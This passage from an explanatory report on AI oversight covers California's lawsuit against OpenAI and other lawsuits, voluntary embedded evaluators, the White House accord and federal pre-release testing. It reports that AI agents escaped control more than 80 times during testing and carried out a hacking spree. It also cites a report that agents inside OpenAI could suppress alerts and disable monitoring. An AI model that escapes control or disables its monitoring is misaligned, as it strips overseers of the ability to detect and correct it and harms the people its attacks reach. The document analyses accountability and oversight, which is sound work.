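- The law of public nuisance covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that unsafe testing endangers businesses, public institutions and internet users.

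A breach of SB 53 could still, in principle, count as an "unlawful" practice under the first law.

The older laws have advantages for the state. OpenAI could argue that its framework did not cover the test in which the agents escaped, as the earlier dispute over "large-scale internal deployment" suggests, but that argument would help it much less against a claim that it misled the public. The state alleges that OpenAI promised strict controls and constant oversight while it removed protections from experimental models and missed signs that agents had already escaped. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies.

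This partly answers the objection about thin promises. A company can leave a commitment out of its SB 53 framework, but if it advertises the commitment elsewhere and breaks it, the state may be able to sue for deception. A cautious lawyer would then advise the company to promise less everywhere.

The state wants the court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend on how the court counts violations. If it found one for each of 100,000 customers who had seen a misleading statement, each defendant would owe $250 million.

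The investigation has already led OpenAI to give the attorney general's office one new figure: it said it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK pointed out that the company reported these cases itself and that they were not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The state says it needs much more information. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI had answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages.

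OpenAI replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that since the attack the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and worked constructively with the attorney general's office. Anthropic's and Meta's own incidents support the point that OpenAI is not alone. But the deception claim is about whether OpenAI described its safeguards accurately, and the other companies' incidents do not help to establish that.

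The state also used OpenAI's own disclosures against it. According to the Associated Press, Bonta cited a company report that agents working inside OpenAI could suppress alerts and disable monitoring. Other developers may conclude that publishing bad news is dangerous and report only what they cannot hide, as Provan's field staff did. Compulsory incident reporting reduces this problem because staying silent then also carries a legal risk.

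No court had ruled on these allegations by 17 November. The lawsuit came too late to have caused the training pauses and stricter monitoring that OpenAI introduced over the summer, though the investigation may have encouraged the later measures.

### Other cases that could restrict development

Some plaintiffs want outside oversight as well as fines. Florida sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without such oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reported in November that the request was still pending. If the judge grants it, OpenAI will not be able to choose whether to have outside oversight.

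Eight other states sued OpenAI in October. They want a court to stop it from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models share human values, which nobody knows how to test. The nonprofits in the November case, which include Public Citizen, ask the court to halt development of the most advanced models at five companies. Like California, they rely on the state's unfair-competition law and allege a public nuisance.

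Several state attorneys general have also used public pressure, jointly demanding information about the Hugging Face breach, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

OpenAI answered Florida's request by saying it had paused training of its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The pause followed the incident of 20 September, so it is not good evidence that Florida's lawyers changed the company's plans.

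### Evaluators and auditors invited by the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have also offered to give outside evaluators access without a court or new law requiring it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, people from outside organisations who work inside a developer. The news agency ANI reported that Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI.

An embedded evaluator could see much more than someone who reads a system card. Before the Hugging Face attack, an evaluator who could read the alerts and test logs might have raised the alarm about early signs of escaping agents. One who received only a monthly summary from managers would probably have missed them. Direct access matters more because, as Johnson reported, METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they are testing.

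The commitment is voluntary, so the company can decide whom to admit, who pays them and which records they may open. An evaluator can stop a launch only if the company gives it that power. Without that power, the evaluator is in much the same position as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, though it has less to lose by disagreeing. It would have more to lose if its organisation depended on the developer for income or continued access.

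On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to Forbes' *White House releases ‘Accord’ between billionaire AI execs* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Power's warning about auditors who check internal controls instead of the work itself applies to this arrangement.

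The federal government also tests models before release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. After Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, the White House briefly considered requiring a review, but the order it issued in June made participation voluntary, according to CSIS. The testers work for the government, which removes one conflict of interest, but they cannot block a release.

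| Check | Who picks and pays the checker | What the checker sees | Can it stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | The developer, unless it agrees to another arrangement | Whatever records and systems the developer opens | Only if the developer grants that power |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The developer, unless it agrees to another arrangement | Internal controls, as far as the developer allows | No legal power |
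| Federal testing before release | The government | The model, if the developer takes part | No |
| European Commission evaluation, for comparison | The Commission | The model and any documents it demands | It can restrict or withdraw a model in the EU |

On 12 June the US government used export controls to block anyone who was not a US citizen from using Mythos and Fable. The government can therefore act quickly against a model that worries it, but export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners and do not protect against dangerous users in the US.

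Developers could give the voluntary checks more force by signing contracts that let an independent body assign the evaluators and pay them from a shared fund. They could also agree in advance not to launch until the evaluators have reported. If a company advertised such an arrangement and then hid test logs from its evaluators, it might face the same kind of deception claim California has brought against OpenAI.
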